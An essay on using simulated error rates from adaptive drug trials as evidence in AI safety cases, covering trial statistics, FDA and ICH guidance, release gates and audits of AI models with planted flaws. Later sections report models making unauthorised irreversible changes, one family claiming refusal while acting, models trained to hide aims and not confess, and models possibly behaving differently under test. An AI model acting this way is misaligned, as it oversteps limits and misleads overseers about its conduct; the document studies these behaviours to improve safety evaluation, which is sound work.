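# Simulation-Based Operating Characteristics as Evidence in AI Safety Cases

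## Adaptive trials, operating characteristics and safety cases

The operating characteristics of a decision procedure describe how it performs over many uses, including how often it leads to a wrong conclusion, how often it detects a real effect, and how long it takes. Medical statisticians calculate them for a clinical trial before the first patient enrols. A formula is enough for a simple trial, but many newer trials have no usable formula, so statisticians simulate the trial thousands of times with artificial patients and count the mistakes. Drug regulators accept these counts as evidence under stated conditions.

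AI developers have a related problem, because nobody can prove that a large AI model will behave safely in use. The argument for releasing one has to rest largely on tests, and each test is a decision procedure with its own error rate. Engineers in other dangerous industries set out such arguments in a document called a safety case. How much simulated error rates could contribute to an AI safety case depends on what they mean in a drug trial, which takes some statistics to explain.

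### A trial with two arms

*The Stroke Hyperglycemia Insulin Network Effort (SHINE) trial* (Connor, Broglio and colleagues, 2015) describes the design of SHINE, a trial of insulin treatment in stroke patients with high blood sugar. One group, or arm, received standard insulin injections under the skin. The other received insulin into a vein, to hold blood sugar within tighter limits. After 90 days, doctors scored each patient's recovery as a success or a failure. The investigators expected a 25% success rate in the standard arm and judged that a difference of 7 percentage points between the arms would matter clinically.

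The null hypothesis is that the two arms have the same success rate. Even if they do, luck will put one arm ahead, so the trial needs a rule for how large a gap counts as evidence. A Type I error happens when luck produces a gap that large and the investigators conclude that a treatment works when it does not. Investigators usually limit the chance of this to 2.5% when they test only for benefit (a one-sided test). SHINE tested for a difference in either direction (a two-sided test), with a limit of 5%, or 2.5% each way.

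Power is the probability that a procedure approves something that deserves approval. With 1,400 patients, SHINE had 80% power to detect the 7-point difference, so such a trial would miss a real benefit of that size about one time in five. A stricter threshold for approval makes Type I errors rarer but lowers power unless the investigators enrol more patients.

The trial does not set out to measure the success rate under standard care, but this rate affects how much the results vary by chance, and so it can change the error rates. Statisticians call such a quantity a nuisance parameter. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) also counts operational quantities, such as the speed at which patients enrol, as nuisance parameters.

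This complicates the definition of Type I error. The null hypothesis holds if both arms succeed 25% of the time, and it holds equally well if both succeed 35% of the time, and the procedure may have a different error rate in each case. FDA therefore uses "Type I error probability" for the worst case:

$$\alpha = \max_{\theta \in \Theta_0} P_\theta(\text{the trial ends in a conclusion of benefit})$$

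Here $\theta$ is one full set of assumptions about the world, and $\Theta_0$ is the collection of all such sets in which the treatment has no effect. Each simulation uses only one $\theta$, so simulations can miss the maximum over $\Theta_0$.

### Looking twice

Suppose the investigators test the data halfway through, stop if the treatment looks good, and otherwise test again at the end, using the ordinary 2.5% threshold both times. In 1,000 such trials of worthless drugs, about 25 would pass at the halfway test, and about 17 of the remaining 975 would pass at the end. The false positive rate is therefore a little over 4% rather than 2.5%.

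The calculation is short. Write $Z_1$ for the standardised result from the first half of the patients and $Z'$ for the result from the second half alone. If the drug does nothing, both follow the standard normal curve, and the result at the end is $Z_2 = (Z_1 + Z')/\sqrt{2}$. The chance of a false success is

$$P(Z_1 > 1.96) + P(Z_1 \le 1.96 \text{ and } Z_2 > 1.96) \approx 0.025 + 0.017.$$

The second term is smaller than the first because the final test reuses the data from the first half, so a drug whose halfway results were poor by chance tends to have unimpressive final results too.

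The error rate rises with the number of looks. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated it for repeated two-sided tests at the 5% level as 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Trials at the time faced this problem in practice. Of the 40 cancer trials in a survey that Pocock reports, 33 had already analysed interim results, and 22 of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules had no such rule.

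The remedy is to make each test stricter. For two looks, Pocock gives a two-sided level of 2.94% per test, which brings the total back to 5%. In exchange, the investigators get the option to stop early. FDA estimates that one halfway look, with a commonly used stopping rule, reduces the expected number of patients by roughly 15% if the drug works as well as hoped.

### When no formula is available

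A trial with a planned option to stop early is the simplest adaptive design. FDA defines an adaptive design as one with "prospectively planned modifications to one or more aspects" that depend on data accumulating from the trial's own subjects. "Prospectively planned" means that the investigators fix the rule for changing the trial before they see any comparison between the arms. Stopping is only one possible change. STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial, had rules for dropping treatments that performed badly, and a trial of a human papillomavirus vaccine began with three doses and carried one forward.

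Many of these trials also use Bayesian decision rules. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior (a statement of what was plausible before the trial) and updates it with the data to give a probability that the treatment is better. The investigators act if that probability passes a threshold. A conventional test instead measures how surprising the data would be if the treatment did nothing. PREVAIL II, a trial of the antibody treatment ZMapp in Ebola patients, used the Bayesian approach, and its plan allowed an analysis after every two patients once each group had 12. According to the systematic review *Anti-Ebola therapy for patients with Ebola virus disease*, 8 of 36 patients died with ZMapp and 13 of 35 without it. The probability that ZMapp was superior was 91.2%, below the 97.5% threshold the investigators had set in advance.

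Repeated looks at the data can push a trial's error rate above the 2.5% that a 97.5% threshold suggests. Ryan, Brock and colleagues (2020), in *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses*, show by simulation that each extra chance to stop for success tends to raise the share of ineffective treatments that pass. Chances to stop for failure tend to lower that share, but they also reduce power. Some Bayesians object that this share is the wrong thing to count, because the final probability depends on the data and the prior, however many times anyone looked along the way, and a doctor should care about that probability. This is a good argument for someone interpreting one finished trial. But a regulator is choosing a procedure that many sponsors will use, some of them with drugs that do not work, and needs to know how often those drugs will pass. Ryan and colleagues note that regulators currently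 ask for control of Type I error in late-stage trials, whether the design is Bayesian or frequentist.

Statisticians working with the SHINE team combined these features in an alternative Bayesian design, which they called a Goldilocks design. It allows up to nine interim looks, the first at 500 patients and the rest at intervals of 100. At each look, the trial stops for futility if the predicted chance of eventual success with all 1,400 patients is below 5%. If the predicted chance of success with the patients already enrolled is above 99%, enrolment stops, and the analysts run the final test once the last 90-day results are in. Some patients have only a six-week score at the time of a look, so a further statistical model uses it to predict their 90-day outcomes.

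Calculating the error rate from a formula would require the joint distribution of all nine pairs of predictions and the final result, where the final number of patients also depends on the earlier predictions. The two-look trial required only the joint distribution of two normal variables with a known correlation. FDA says that for complex designs, the distributions are either impossible to derive or too hard to compute with.

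Connor and colleagues conclude that two features of the SHINE trial, each well understood separately, do "not add up to a well-understood design". The design that the investigators actually ran combined scheduled interim analyses with a rule for enlarging the trial. The rule used the success rate pooled across both arms, so that nobody had to see which arm was ahead. It treated a high pooled rate as a sign that patients on standard care were doing better than expected. But a very effective treatment also raises the pooled rate. The rule could then add patients and delay the first analysis in exactly the trials where stopping early would have been welcome.

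### Simulating the trial

Simulation replaces the missing formula with counting. For the Goldilocks design it goes like this:

1. Choose a scenario, which is one full set of assumptions. Here, 25% of patients succeed in both arms, 33 patients enrol each month and nobody drops out.
2. Generate artificial patients under those assumptions. The part of the program that does this is the data-generating model. In the crudest version, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each patient and records a success if the number is below 0.25.
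3. Apply the decision rule to them exactly as the trial would, with every interim look in its place.
4. Record the conclusion. This completes one repetition.
5. Repeat, in this case 10,000 times, and divide the number of wrong conclusions by the number of repetitions.

The method works because the person running the simulation sets the true treatment effect. In a real trial, nobody can be sure whether a positive result came from an effective drug or from chance. In this scenario the treatment has no effect by construction, so every conclusion of benefit is a Type I error. If the scenario instead gives the treatment arm a 32% success rate, the share of simulated trials that conclude benefit is the power, which was about 80%. Where a formula exists, simulation agrees with it. For example, 100,000 repetitions of the two-look trial above would produce a little over 4,000 false successes, give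 or take random variation.

Statisticians also use simulation to set the rule. For the Goldilocks design, they calibrated the final threshold, meaning they adjusted it until the simulated Type I error rate fell below 2.5%, and settled on a required probability of 0.979. The simulations also revealed that the trial could stop enrolment because success looked almost certain, then miss its threshold once the last patients' results came in. This happened in 0.5% of such early stops when the treatment had the hoped-for benefit, and in 6% when it had none. The risk of such a reversal was one reason the SHINE investigators kept their original design.

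All of these numbers depend on the scenario. Connor and colleagues checked the Type I error rate of the Goldilocks design in only one scenario, with 25% success in both arms and 33 patients a month, and note that it could be higher or lower in others. *Bayesian group sequential designs for phase III emergency medicine trials* reports simulations of alternative designs for PARAMEDIC2, a cardiac arrest trial. The Type I error rate rose with the assumed survival rate, and might have exceeded the 5% limit if 8% or more of the patients in both arms survived. Survival was a nuisance parameter, and a simulation at a single lower rate would have missed the problem.

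The data-generating model also relies on assumptions. For SHINE, the link between six-week and 90-day recovery came from the records of an earlier stroke trial. The simulation of the original design was also slightly simpler than the trial that took place. It left out a scheme that shifts new patients towards the arm that is doing better, because publishing the details could have influenced doctors who were still enrolling patients.

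### Safety cases

The standard definition of a safety case comes from a UK military standard, Def Stan 00-056. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's online guidance, gives the definition as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must make a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment.

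A safety case has three parts. The claim is the top-level statement, for instance that an AI customer service agent will not leak account details when a particular bank uses it in a specified way. The evidence is what the developer has measured or established. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the part people are most tempted to skip. Suppose the evidence is a simulation in which a test procedure passed a leaky agent in only 1% of repetitions. Someone still has to explain why the simulated leaky agents resemble those that might occur in practice, why the simulated customers resemble the bank's customers, and why 1% is low enough.

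Passing an unsafe system is a false clearance, the AI counterpart of a Type I error. The parallel is fairly close because in both drug trials and safety cases, the burden of proof is on the party seeking approval. A drug trial starts from the presumption that the drug does nothing, and a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe.

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries adopted them after accidents discredited the practice of simply following design rules. They reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024. That March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of deployment is below some threshold, such as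 0.1%. It sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, outside controls prevent it, the system can be trusted, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. In October, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) described how companies and governments might use such documents. In its illustrative sketch, the risk of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is unacceptable if the probability is one in ten million or more per year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues object that the AI versions concentrate on release and neglect the rest of a system's life.

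Claims of this kind include a probability, which needs evidence to support it. A developer can't release a model thousands of times and count the catastrophes, just as a sponsor can't run the same drug trial thousands of times on real patients. Simulation is the obvious substitute in both cases. A simulated patient is little more than a weighted coin flip, with odds that doctors can check against decades of records, but nobody has a comparably simple and well-tested description of how an AI model behaves. What can simulated error rates establish about an AI system, and under what conditions?

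## How drug regulators came to accept simulated error rates

Critics have long objected that simulation cannot prove that a trial controls Type I error. Participants repeated this objection at a 2009 forum run by FDA and the Drug Information Association, a professional body, and it is logically correct. A simulation covers only one scenario, and FDA accepts that the null hypothesis is nearly always compatible with infinitely many. The calculation for the two-look trial covers almost all of them at once, because the standardised result follows nearly the same curve whether 25% or 35% of patients recover.

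The formulas also fall somewhat short of proof, because most of them describe the limit as the number of patients grows very large, and a real trial has 300 patients, or 1,400. A formula therefore gives an approximate error rate for the whole range of scenarios. A simulation estimates the error rate at a few points in that range, as precisely as the number of repetitions allows, but the difficulty is that it does not directly estimate the error rate between those points.

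European regulators took these gaps seriously. Collignon and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the regulators wanted special justification for designs that rely on simulation to show control of Type I error. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and FDA had each published advice on adaptive trials by then, but Bretz, Rantell and Koch point out in *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials* that the two did not fully agree.

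### Congress, the pilot and the 2019 guidance

In the United States, the push came partly from Congress. Section 3021 of the 21st Century Cures Act, passed in 2016, required FDA to issue guidance on novel trial designs. According to FDA (2020), the guidance had to cover how to use these designs in drug development and review, how companies can get feedback on modelling and simulation, and what information they should submit. FDA responded with its adaptive design guidance in November 2019 and a shorter document on complex innovative designs in December 2020. Neither is binding, so a company can take another approach if it satisfies the law, and FDA still decides case by case whether a design is good enough.

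In the 2019 document, FDA answers the old objection by asking for less than proof. A sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) can argue from all its simulations together that the maximum error rate "likely does not exceed a desired level". Medical experts rule out scenarios that are implausible for the disease, and statisticians may be able to show that some scenarios must have lower error rates than others. The sponsor then runs simulations on a grid covering the remaining scenarios. FDA says this could be sufficient evidence that the error rate is controlled across the range the grid covers. The argument relies on medical judgment, so it can fail if the medical experts are wrong about the disease.

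"Complex innovative design" has no fixed definition, but FDA uses the term for designs that companies have rarely or never used to provide substantial evidence of effectiveness, the legal standard for approving a drug. Many of these designs rely on simulation. The company should explain what the novel design offers over a conventional one, perhaps with a detailed comparison of operating characteristics, and submit a report of its simulations. FDA also encourages companies to discuss the simulations early. For example, the two sides can meet after the mid-stage trials and before the large confirmatory ones to agree on which scenarios to explore and what to assume about enrolment and the likely results in the control group.

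These meetings probably matter as much as the statistical advice. The sponsor wants a low error rate and could get one by leaving out the scenarios that would raise it. FDA has no such motive and can ask for those scenarios before the trial starts, when the design is still easy to change. For this to work in AI, someone outside the developer would need the authority to demand more scenarios and the expertise to know which ones.

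FDA set up a pilot programme to provide more of these meetings, with senior decision-makers present as well as the review teams. It was due to run from 30 August 2018 to 30 September 2022. Three of the trials that came through it, each with a Bayesian analysis, give an idea of what companies wanted:

- A trial of several treatments across several chronic pain conditions. The analysis pools placebo patients within a condition, and it also lets evidence that a treatment works in one condition count towards the others.
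- A trial in children with multiple sclerosis, designed to show that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. It draws on historical studies of the existing drug, so that fewer children need to receive it in the new trial.
- A placebo-controlled trial in epilepsy with myoclonic-atonic seizures, a rare form of the disease. It draws on earlier trials of the same drug in other types of epilepsy.

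All three borrow, meaning that they use data from outside the patient group in question. This creates a problem that the Goldilocks design for SHINE did not have. If the epilepsy drug works in the other types but not in this one, the borrowed data will bias the analysis towards concluding that it works here too, and the Type I error rate will depend on how strongly those data influence the result. Simulation can measure this effect for any assumed mismatch between old and new patients, but it can't show how large the actual mismatch is.

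FDA published the epilepsy and multiple sclerosis designs as case studies, so they are evidence of what reviewers were willing to discuss. Approvals would be stronger evidence, but less is available. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes the case of Rebyota, a product made from donated gut bacteria that prevents repeat infections with *Clostridioides difficile*. FDA approved Rebyota in 2022, supported by a final trial whose main analysis used a Bayesian model to add data from an earlier trial. But FDA's account of the case includes no simulated error rate, and borrowing from an earlier trial of the same product for the same use is about the easiest kind of borrowing to defend.

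An older example, the heart failure trial PARADIGM-HF, used a standard stopping design, for which formulas exist, and stopped early at the third of three planned interim analyses. Neither case is a clear example of a drug approved based on a simulated error rate. FDA's acceptance is easier to document in its guidance than in its approvals.

### The international draft

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings regulators and the drug industry together to write common guidelines, which its members then adopt. It agreed on the outline for a guideline on adaptive trials in November 2019, the same month FDA published its own, but did not release a draft until June 2025.

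ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) keeps the substance of the European position. ICH notes that it is impossible to simulate every set of nuisance parameters consistent with a useless treatment, "even in the simplest trial designs". Designs in which simulation is critical to understanding Type I error therefore carry more uncertainty, and ICH expects additional justification for them. FDA also recognizes that simulations cannot cover every case, but is more relaxed about it.

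The practical difference may be small, since much of the justification would be the argument FDA already wants about which scenarios are plausible. ICH goes further by pressing sponsors on whether they need the complexity. It wants few adaptations in a confirmatory trial, a "clear and compelling justification" for the design, and a comparison with alternatives, including non-adaptive ones. Any simulation study should include a benchmark design whose operating characteristics are already well understood.

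Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that drug companies and European industry groups praised the draft overall in their comments to the EMA, but complained that an adaptive design seems to take more effort to justify than a non-adaptive one. The companies have a commercial interest here, because they save money when a trial finishes early, pay for the extra paperwork, and earn revenue from an ineffective drug that passed by chance until the error is discovered.

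The complaint still has some merit. A conventional design may keep patients on an inferior treatment long after the answer is clear, and its sponsor doesn't have to write a special defence of that. ICH also accepts that a carefully planned option to stop early may add minimal uncertainty. But the complaint is weak for designs that depend on simulation. ICH notes that changing the sample size in response to the interim treatment effect can more than double the error rate if the final analysis doesn't correct for the change. A reviewer can check the correction for a standard stopping rule against established theory, but has only the sponsor's simulations for a novel combination of rules, so it seems reasonable to ask the sponsor for more justification.

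E20's status was last clear in September 2026, when a session listed in the American Statistical Association's *Navigating ICH E20* (2026) still treated it as a draft. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) records only one final guideline from the ICH assembly that June, an annex on good clinical practice. The assembly was due to meet again in mid-November, and the guideline adopted after that covers how long drugs keep, according to RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*. There was no sign of a final E20 by early December. Until E20 is final, the older regional guidance remains in force, including FDA's 2019 guidance.

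### When 2.5% is the wrong target

ICH's members could not fully agree on Bayesian methods. A footnote describes that part of the draft as "not fully harmonized" and warns that broad use of these methods may not be justified in all situations. Seven months later, FDA published its own draft on Bayesian methods, which went further.

The draft came when it did partly for commercial reasons. FDA had promised a draft on Bayesian methods in the agreement that sets the fees drug companies pay it for reviews, as one of the goals it and the industry had settled on for handling complex designs. The industry that wanted these designs therefore helped put the draft on FDA's agenda. That is a reason to look closely at the content, which is more careful than this history might suggest.

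In a typical Bayesian trial, the sponsor claims success if

$$P(d > a \mid \text{data}) > c$$

where $d$ is the size of the treatment effect, $a$ is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and $c$ is the required probability. FDA describes several ways to choose $a$ and $c$. One is to set $a$ to zero and calibrate $c$ to the Type I error rate, as the SHINE statisticians did for the Goldilocks design. FDA considers this suitable when the Bayesian machinery is there to run a complex adaptive trial, without bringing in outside evidence.

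For trials that borrow, the same method can defeat the purpose. Suppose earlier trials of a drug in related diseases supply as much information as the new trial will, and their combined standardised result, $Z_{\text{old}}$, is 1.96, just at the usual threshold. If the analyst pools old and new data at full weight, the new trial succeeds when

$$\frac{Z_{\text{old}} + Z_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{2}} > 1.96, \quad \text{that is, when } Z_{\text{new}} > 0.81.$$

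A drug that does nothing in the new disease will pass this test about 21% of the time. To bring the rate back to 2.5%, the analyst has to require $Z_{\text{new}} > 1.96$, which is the ordinary test without the old data. Real designs usually give outside data less weight than this, so the inflation is smaller, but any old evidence that can help a drug pass will also help some useless drugs pass.

FDA's draft therefore allows a sponsor and the agency to agree that a trial need not meet the 2.5% limit on Type I error. They can instead judge the trial by the final probability of benefit. If that probability is 98%, the probability that the drug is ineffective is 2%, and they decide whether 2% is low enough for this disease. This partly accepts the Bayesian objection that Type I error is the wrong thing to measure. But the conclusion then depends heavily on the prior, which has to summarize accurately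 and completely what people knew before the trial.

"False positive" also has a different meaning in FDA's Bayesian sense. The relevant figure is the share of passing drugs that are useless, whereas the Type I error rate is the share of useless drugs that pass. Take 1,000 drugs, each in a trial with 80% power and a 2.5% Type I error rate. If half of the drugs work, about 400 good ones and 12 or 13 useless ones pass, so roughly 3% of the passing drugs are useless. If only one drug in ten works, 80 good ones and 22 or 23 useless ones pass the same test, and the useless share rises to 22%.

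A patient would want to know the second figure, and the public would want to know the equivalent for an AI system that had passed its safety tests. The test procedure alone can't provide it, because somebody also has to estimate what share of the systems that enter testing are unsafe. Drug companies can at least base their estimate on how often similar drugs have failed.

These trials still use simulation, but to test how badly the analysis performs when its prior is wrong. The statistician draws the true treatment effect from one prior, simulates patient data, and analyses the data with the prior planned for the real trial, then repeats this with more pessimistic assumptions about the drug. FDA wants these simulations to cover a plausible range of conflict between the prior and the new data, including the case in which the drug has no effect in the new patients. ICH asks for much the same,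 plus an analysis of the new data without borrowing.

The FDA's Bayesian guidance was probably still a draft in December 2026, 11 months after its release. Its predecessor on complex designs took 15 months to go from draft to final.

### Why regulators could afford to accept it

Simulating Type I errors is easy in one respect, because the treatment does nothing in these scenarios and the modeller doesn't need to know how the drug works. Both arms are simulated as patients on standard care, and hospitals have records of thousands of such patients. In many cases, ICH considers a simple model adequate, such as a normal distribution with its mean and variance taken from earlier trials.

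The rate of false clearance is harder to estimate for AI systems than for drugs. Once the disease is known, "the drug does nothing" almost completely describes a scenario to simulate. For AI, the modeller has to simulate unsafe systems, and "the system is unsafe" leaves most of the scenario unspecified because systems can be unsafe in many ways, some of which have left no records.

Regulators also insist that the sponsor fix the decision rule in advance. This guards against cheating, but simulation requires it for a more basic reason. A program can only repeat a written rule, and the error rate it produces applies only to that rule. Trial committees sometimes have good reason to depart from the plan. For example, an interim analysis might find two doses equally effective but reveal an unexpected safety problem with the higher one. A sensible committee would then reject the higher dose even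 if the rule selected it. ICH therefore recommends statistical methods that stay valid if the committee deviates. If a method requires strict adherence, the protocol must state this.

AI developers would face the same constraint. If a model fails a safety test and the developer makes a small fix and reruns the test, the procedure becomes "test until it passes, up to some number of attempts". Simulating a single attempt gives the wrong error rate for that procedure.

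A fixed rule isn't enough if people behave differently once they know how the trial is going. Doctors who hear that a treatment looks poor may enrol fewer patients, or different ones. ICH describes such effects as "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for", which makes them close to impossible to simulate as well. The solution is to prevent them by showing the interim comparison to an independent committee and keeping it from the sponsor, the doctors and the patients. The simulation is believable partly because this arrangement keeps the real trial close to the simplified one that was simulated. It is harder to see how to keep a capable AI system from noticing facts about its own test.

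The trial then provides a check on the assumptions. FDA gives the example of a cancer so lethal that doctors are confident at least 75% of placebo patients will die within two years, so the sponsor simulates death rates from 75% to 99%. If only 50% of the placebo patients in the real trial die, the sponsor has to run more simulations before anyone can rely on the result. ICH likewise makes the validity of the simulations part of the regulators' review when the trial ends. This works because the trial already includes a placebo group whose deaths are easy to count, so it measures the nuisance parameter as a by-product. A developer could similarly check assumptions about the mix of requests that users send to a deployed model, but has no comparable way to measure the share of harmful behaviour that testers overlook.

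Perhaps the most important reason is that the evidence that a drug works comes from patients who took it, not from these simulations. Suppose the simulations put the Type I error rate at 2.5% when it is really 4%. Useless drugs will pass more often than they should, but 96% of them will still fail, and every drug that passes will have beaten its comparison group in a real trial. If a developer instead simulated the AI system's own behaviour and offered that as the evidence of safety, a mistake in the simulation could reverse the conclusion, because there would be no second source of data to limit the damage.

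## Deciding what to simulate: the test procedure or the AI system

The simulations for SHINE did not model what insulin does in the body. Simulations of this kind evaluate only the procedure for testing a drug, and the real trial then tests whether the drug helps.

The direct counterpart in AI is a simulation of the test procedure. A developer's rule for deciding whether to release a model is often called a gate. The simulation applies the gate to artificial systems constructed to be unsafe, and the fraction it clears is the gate's false clearance rate. This rate describes the gate and provides no evidence about a particular model's safety until the developer runs the gate on that model.

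AI developers also use "simulation" to mean running the AI system itself in an artificial setting. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models 20 office tasks in a mock company's software and checked the database after each run for irreversible changes that the task did not authorise. In one task, the model had to wait for an approval board before changing an IT system. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs.

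These runs test the real model in a mock company. A laboratory experiment, which tests the real drug on a stand-in for the patient, is probably a better comparison than either a drug trial or a simulation of one. FDA's acceptance of simulated error rates doesn't cover such runs and supports them only by analogy, for instance as a reason to state the assumptions in advance. The developer still has to argue that behaviour in the mock company predicts behaviour in a real one, including that the model doesn't act differently because it recognises the test.

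The two uses of simulation can be combined. If Opus 4.6's true rate of breaking the approval rule is 5 in 32, an audit that runs the task once will miss the problem 84% of the time, and an audit that requires 16 clean runs will miss it about 7% of the time. Runs in the mock company give the failure rate, and the calculation converts it into each audit's error rate. Across the 13 pairs of model and task that produced damage in Khurdi's first group of models, a one-run audit would miss the problem 80% of the time on average.

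### Translating the statistical terms

The null hypothesis is that the system is unsafe, and testing it requires a numerical definition of "unsafe". *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a failure rate at or above a tolerance the user sets. A Type I error, or false clearance, is clearing a system at or above that tolerance, and power is the probability of clearing one below it. A test with low power holds back safe systems, which costs money and gives developers a reason to look for a more lenient test.

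Some AI auditors put the burden of proof on showing that a system is unsafe, rather than on showing that it is safe. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) defines the "model's null" as the hypothesis that the system has no weak spot, meaning no sizeable group of cases on which it performs below a threshold. A Type I error against this hypothesis is a false alarm, in which the audit reports a weak spot that doesn't exist. An audit can therefore control Type I error at 5% and still clear unsafe systems most of the time, so readers of a safety case need to know which hypothesis such a figure refers to.

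Zhou and colleagues add an "auditor's null", the hypothesis that the auditor's search will eventually find a weak spot. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit. They compare the two nulls to a trial's stopping boundaries for success and futility. Inferring from a pass that the system is sound in general requires the strong assumption that the auditor's search would find a weak spot whenever one exists.

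The nuisance parameters include the mix of users, the tools the system can reach, and the effort testers put into elicitation (drawing out behaviour the system doesn't readily show). Each can change the failure rate measured at the gate without changing how dangerous the system will be in use. For example, a chat-only test can't reveal that a model deletes customer records. Grading is another source of error. In Khurdi's study, one model family made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused, and graders who read only the transcript scored those runs as safe.

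The match between elicitation effort and the death rate on placebo is weaker than the others. The death rate depends on the patients, so the sponsor can't alter it by trying less hard. But someone, usually the developer, chooses how much effort to put into elicitation, and less effort makes the test easier to pass.

Adaptive design carries over from clinical trials to AI evaluation with fewer problems. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a UK AI Security Institute method that stops sampling a test question once its estimate is precise enough. In nine validation settings, the method removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs and reached equivalent overall conclusions. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies Pocock's corrections for repeated looks to model evaluation, for the same reason that trials need them.

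Testers may also add tests after an ambiguous result, or choose among checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Both practices change the false clearance rate, even though developers may not think of them as part of the statistical design.

### A gate with two looks

Suppose a system is unsafe if it fails in 1% of uses or more. The gate runs 500 tests and clears the system if it fails 2 or fewer. If the system fails 3 to 5, the gate runs 500 more tests and clears it if it fails no more than 6 of the 1,000. Otherwise the gate rejects the system. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time averages 5 failures in 500 tests, so a limit of 2 looks strict.

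If the tests are independent, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, and this gate is simple enough to need no simulation. Write $X_1$ and $X_2$ for the failures in the two batches. At a true rate of 1%, the probability of clearance is

$$P(X_1 \le 2) + \sum_{k=3}^{5} P(X_1 = k)\,P(X_2 \le 6-k) \approx 0.123 + 0.066 = 0.189.$$

The first look alone clears the system about 12% of the time, and the whole rule about 19%. Higher failure rates make clearance less likely, so a 1% failure rate is the worst case. The developer has to tighten the rule at both looks to bring false clearance under 5%. The table compares the original rule with two that do this.

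| Rule | Clears a system that fails 1% of the time | Clears one that fails 0.5% | Clears one that fails 0.1% | Average tests at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear at 0–2, retest at 3–5, then clear at 6 or fewer in total | 18.9% | 80% | over 99.9% | 507 |
| Clear at 0–1, retest at 2–3, then clear at 3 or fewer in total | 4.4% | 38% | 98.6% | 544 |
| Clear at 0, retest at 1–4, then clear at 4 or fewer in total | 3.2% | 45% | 99.6% | 697 |

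Either of the stricter rules would do. The last has lower false clearance and higher power, but requires more testing. Under either rule, a very safe system that fails in 0.1% of uses still clears at least 98.6% of the time. However, more than half of systems that fail 0.5% of the time would fail the gate, even though they count as safe under the definition.

The 4.4% of the middle rule is only as good as its assumptions. Suppose an automated grader misses one failure in five and never raises a false alarm. Feng and colleagues give the general relation:

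$$\text{recorded failure rate} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{true failure rate}$$

TPR is the share of real failures the grader flags, and FPR is the share of good answers it flags by mistake. A true failure rate of 1% is recorded as 0.8%, and false clearance rises from 4.4% to about 11%.

A wrong mix of users can cause larger errors. Suppose the system leaks data in 4% of password-reset requests and never otherwise. If a quarter of real requests are password resets, it fails in 1% of uses. But if only a tenth of the test requests are password resets, the failure rate in testing is 0.4%, and the gate clears the system about 54% of the time.

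Choosing among checkpoints has a similar effect. If a developer tests five checkpoints in turn, each with a 1% failure rate, at least one will pass the test in about 20% of cases.

Each of these effects is easy to calculate alone. In a real gate they occur together, and failures also cluster because many tests are variations on the same prompt. Simulation is useful here, as it was for the Goldilocks design, but it needs inputs, including the grader's miss rate, which is hard to get.

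Feng and colleagues estimate the grader's error rate from a small set of human-labelled answers, then lower the gate's limit to allow for both the grader's errors and the uncertainty in the estimate. In one of their illustrations, people label 100 answers, the grader labels 10,000, and the tolerated failure rate is 25%, so the 100 answers contain plenty of failures. If the tolerated rate were 1%, 100 answers would contain about one failure, which is too few to estimate how often the grader misses failures.

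### Planting flaws to measure an audit

One solution is to create the failures deliberately. Researchers train a flaw into a real AI model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and see whether they find it. Like the statistician who sets the treatment effect, the researchers know the right answer. Such a model is called a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

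In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed validating audits by testing them on a model trained to pursue a hidden aim. Their model's aim was to get high scores from the automated scorer used in training, even where the scorer was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found it. This shows that auditors can find a hidden aim, but four teams give only a very rough detection rate, and the same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

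Researchers can restart an AI auditor from scratch as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), researchers gave the same model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and inspect its internals. The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. A different agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The 42% may be optimistic because the researchers developed the first agent on the same model they tested it on.

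Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and could name ten suspected behaviours at the end of each examination. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten was correct in 35.5% of examinations. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. If the gate clears a system whenever the investigator misses the planted behaviour, the false clearance rate is 42% even with the best tool.

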